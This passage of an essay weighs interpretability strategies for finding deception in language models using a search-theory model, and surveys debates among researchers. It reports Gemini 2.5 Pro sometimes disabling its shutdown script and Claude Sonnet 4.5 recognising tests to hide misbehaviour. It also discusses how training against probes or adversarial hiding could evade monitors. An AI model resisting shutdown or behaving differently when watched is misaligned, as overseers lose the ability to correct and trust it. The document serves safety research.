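Now let one box be the easy sites in a language model, the other the hard sites, and a search one research project. Suppose a mechanism for deception has a 0.3 probability of being at the easy sites, where a project would find it half the time, and a 0.7 probability of being at the hard sites, where a project would find it 5% of the time. All projects take equally long. These numbers and those in the calculations that follow are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

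| Failed searches of the easy sites | Chance it is at the easy sites | Chance it is at the hard sites | Chance the next easy search finds it | Chance the next hard search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 82.4% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 90.3% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% |

The best plan is to search the easy sites three times and then turn to the hard ones. A fourth search of the easy sites becomes worthwhile only after 13 failed searches of the hard ones. The drunk man in the joke is right to begin under the streetlight if he might have dropped his keys there, but he is wrong to keep looking only there.

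The plan also depends on how long each project takes. If a project at the hard sites took four times as long as one at the easy sites, following the rule would mean searching the easy sites five times before turning to the hard ones.

The rule also assumes that each search is an independent attempt. Projects that use the same kind of dictionary are not independent, because if the first one misses a mechanism for lack of a suitable feature, the others probably will too. Further projects would then have almost no chance of success, so researchers should switch sooner. The model also leaves out false alarms, although probes and circuit searches can produce plausible results even in random networks.

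### Why finding nothing is weak reassurance

A researcher can show that deceptive mechanisms exist by finding one. A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe has a harder task, because a search that finds nothing gives little evidence about the parts of the model it did not cover.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and a 30% chance that the mechanism, if it exists, is at the easy sites. A perfect search of those sites finds nothing. The remaining risk is

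$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%$$

Even a flawless search of the easy sites removes little more than a quarter of the risk. To reduce the risk to 1%, all the searches together would need about a 91% chance of finding the mechanism if it existed. If each project has a 5% chance of success, that would take another 40 projects at the hard sites, all finding nothing. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and finding nothing at the easy sites could easily create such confidence.

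Searching only the easy sites is less reassuring if the mechanism's location depends on the search. Lidbetter also reviews games in which an opponent hides the object and wants to delay its discovery. One natural strategy for the opponent is to hide the object in each box with probability proportional to $t_j/q_j$, which makes every box equally attractive to search first. In the example, the object would then be at the hard sites 91% of the time, and a perfect search of the easy sites that finds nothing would lower a 10% risk only to 9.2%.

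A language model could end up in a similar state without trying to hide anything. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, training may favour forms of deception that the probe can't detect.

### Can researchers build new streetlights?

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, critics have extended the streetlight complaint from the choice of components to the choice of research topics. One critic, who favours theoretical work, objected that interpretability researchers look inside language models for concepts people already understand, while the dangerous case is a mind that develops ways of thinking new to humans. Researchers answer that they will get to such problems once they have better tools and more experience. The critic replied that postponing the hard problems is searching under a streetlight, and that nothing guarantees a route to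 those problems with quick feedback and clear results.

The other side argued that every topic is hard to study until someone develops methods for it. By one participant's guess, only 100 to 1,000 people worked on interpretability full-time, so a neglected question may be one that nobody has got to yet. The problems that look hard in advance may also differ from the ones that block progress. The critic agreed that developing new methods was worthwhile but expected researchers using the current approach to find few good topics for them. The critic wanted more money to go to newcomers with independent ideas, even if that left less for existing research.

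MLP layers were the hard case in 2021, but researchers had published dictionaries for them by 2024, which supports the optimists. This is weaker evidence about the critic's main worry, because a dictionary that finds familiar concepts in an MLP layer may still miss an unfamiliar one.

In the search model, building a streetlight means raising the chance that a search succeeds. Suppose researchers can build a tool that raises this chance at the hard sites from 5% to 10%, but building it takes as much effort as six projects. If they have enough effort for ten projects in total, they would find the mechanism 47% of the time by searching at once and 36% of the time by building the tool first. With enough effort for 30, they would find it 80% of the time by searching at once and 90% by building the tool first. The case for new methods therefore depends heavily on how much time is left to use them.

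### Why a whole field may stay under the light

The rule for one searcher can fail for a field, because individual researchers bear the burden of exploring while everyone benefits from what they find. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead rational people to stay with a mediocre option.

This version of their model uses made-up payoffs. Each of five projects is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 3 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.1. Five people each choose a project in each of two rounds, and they see every result from the first round before choosing again. They can all choose the same project without reducing its value. If nothing is known in advance, each person tries a different project in the first round, and everyone moves to the best one in the second. Each person's expected total is about 7.0.

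Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 3. Choosing it twice guarantees 6. A person who explores alone expects only 5.3, so nobody explores, and each person ends up with less than they would have expected without the information.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment with five options. Revealing a middling option reduced the group's chance of finding the best outcome by 56% and its total payoff by 5%. They also examined research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for those where early work had found only unpromising genes. One of their methods relied on human genes being cheaper to study if mice have them too, and such genes are a close parallel to tractable sites.

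In interpretability, a site with published dictionaries and a few respectable results could play the role of the middling project. Model components differ from genes in many ways, so the effect may not be the same size, but the finding still suggests that funders should sometimes pay for exploration that no individual researcher would choose. In the experiment, the effect weakened when people who followed others earned less than those who got there first.

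### The case for working backwards from a problem

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers start with a problem that matters for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, rather than with either easy or hard sites. Researchers would then choose a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress on that problem, and use whatever methods work, starting with the simplest.

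Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more work to develop, did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a vector could contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes the misbehaviour it seems to reveal, though they doubt this happened here.

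In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. The team draws a similar lesson from its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. It spent months improving reconstruction without learning whether the autoencoders were useful, then learned much more by trying them on specific tasks.

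*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team selects projects, first keeping those that are critical to AGI going well, then those that suit interpretability researchers, and finally those it can test on current models. The last filter deliberately favors problems that are easier to study now. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models. One example is deception by models that reason in vectors instead of words, which the team considers extremely important but too uncertain to study productively yet. The critic on LessWrong objects to this kind of postponement.

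Nanda and colleagues also accept that their methods favour what is easy to see. They suspect that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that past successes came from the clear structure. Nanda guesses that deception is part of the clear structure, but he isn't sure. If he is wrong, the team's approach could miss deception.

This uncertainty is one reason Nanda supports defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards back one another up. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described probes as a simple, boring technique that works, and called for a portfolio of methods. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 30% of deceptive replies, and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 15%. If the probe catches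 only replies that the text monitor also catches, they still miss 30%. Two probes at neighbouring layers of the residual stream may give less protection than one probe and a method that examines attention, even if the attention method is worse on its own.

### Does the pragmatic approach crowd out understanding?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the DeepMind proposal that planning for impact steers people away from important science. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that most progress comes from incremental work. He added that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would work.

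Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research sometimes leads to breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they think researchers already do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They recommend setting a time limit on exploration, often two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of the findings.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different complaint. It distinguishes two standards for judging research: how well it helps people understand a model, and how much it improves some measure of safety. Under the second standard, researchers who use internal methods have to deal with the complexity of those methods while competing with simpler ones. Over time, the work that survives is whatever improved the measure, even if it didn't help anyone understand how the model works.

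Nanda and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to test understanding with proxy tasks. A team that claims to have found a mechanism can predict what an intervention will do, or try to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. These tests reward real understanding, but only of behaviour that someone can already produce and measure. A first, incomplete explanation of why attention heads attend where they do would score poorly.

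### The case for full reverse engineering

Other researchers still aim for a full account of how a network works. Sharkey and colleagues themselves use the phrase "streetlight interpretability" to describe choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study. They note that attempts to explain arbitrary behaviour have gone less well, but they regard such weaknesses as open problems whose solution could bring large benefits. Lee Sharkey's work on splitting a model's weights into parts, known as VPD, is one attempt at a solution.

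Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, gives two main arguments for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the first, he compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. His second argument is that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future models.

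Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentences, but they didn't try to explain the MLP layers. Gao's group has since explained behaviour of similar complexity using about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head).

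These simpler circuits come from models that the group trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not direct. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and expects researchers to learn from it how to interpret larger ones. This approach may be a good bet if researchers have decades, but it offers little help with a model that a developer wants to release next month.

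A reply to Gao's post objects that language models contain far more detail about the world than one person could hold in mind. Someone might answer a single question about a model by studying only the relevant parts, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model interferes. Self-repair makes this hard in practice. The objection applies much more strongly to proving that a model is safe than to finding one harmful mechanism.

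Another commenter defended ambitious work because it may eventually achieve more. Simple detectors become less reliable as developers optimise against them, while a full explanation might let developers correct the cause of a problem. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to make advanced systems understandable before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

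The two camps partly overlap. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and lists Sharkey among them. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and want some researchers to continue it.

### Should researchers search inside models at all?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the field deserves fewer resources. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the same to be true of AI. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation that fits in a paragraph must leave out almost everything, probably including unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

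Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model performed one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, the parts they had found explained the model's behavior less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from more than a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent".

They prefer representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to monitor or change a model's behaviour. This still means looking inside the model, mostly at sites that are already easy to read and change. Their argument therefore applies more to tracing mechanisms than to using activations, and following it would direct even more effort to the easy sites.

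In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to several kinds of scepticism, including the view that neural networks are too complex to explain. He replies that biologists have not given up on explaining living things, which are harder to study than networks that people built and can inspect in every part. He also lists practical benefits of interpretability research. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers.

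Biologists have learned a great deal about mechanisms, but they rarely explain a whole organism from its molecules. Their experience supports both Potts, who gives good reasons to expect useful partial explanations, and Hendrycks and Hiscott, who give good reasons to doubt complete ones.

Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and the company fixed it through training and changes to the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody studied circuits or activations to find or fix it. If he were responsible for assessing a model, Potts would rely on large teams of adversarial testers in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

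The audit of Sonnet 4.5 later that year came close to what he had asked for. Behavioural tests had become unreliable, and a method that changed the model's activations helped to make them reliable again. This makes it hard to claim that interpretability in the broad sense has almost no returns. The audit is much weaker evidence for the value of searching for complete mechanisms, because the researchers succeeded without finding one.

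Daniel Tan points out that people practised inoculation long before Robert Koch developed his germ theory of disease, so a treatment can work before anyone understands why. Tan also notes that modern AI systems include tools, extra software and sometimes several models working together. Some of the relevant computation may therefore lie outside any single transformer, and studying that transformer's sites, easy or hard, would not reveal it.

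### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Some of these disputes have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet. Others would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Fact or aim? |
|---|---|
| Does deception depend on clear structure or on the messy remainder? | Fact |
| Will methods that work on today's models work on later ones? | Fact |
| Can people explain a large model well enough to rule out hidden mechanisms? | Fact |
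| How long do researchers have before much more dangerous models arrive? | Fact |
| Is understanding a model worthwhile if it doesn't reduce risk? | Aim |
| Is it enough to reduce risk, or must developers know in advance that a model is safe? | Aim |

Nanda and colleagues state which of their beliefs matter most. They want AGI to go well and their work to pay off within about ten years. The ten-year target rests partly on a forecast, since they give substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years, and partly on a view about method, since they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. Someone whose main aim is to understand neural networks could accept the forecast and still choose different projects.

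Ngo and Shah disagree on the last question in the table. Ngo values scientific approaches partly because, if they succeed, people will know it beforehand. Shah would accept a method that lowers the risk without offering that assurance.

How to use the search model also depends on the researcher's aim. With the illustrative numbers, someone who wants the first clear example of a deceptive mechanism should start with three projects at the easy sites. Someone who must certify that a model contains no such mechanism should spend most of the effort on the hard sites, or on tools that make them easier to search, because searching the easy sites alone could never bring the risk below 7.2%.
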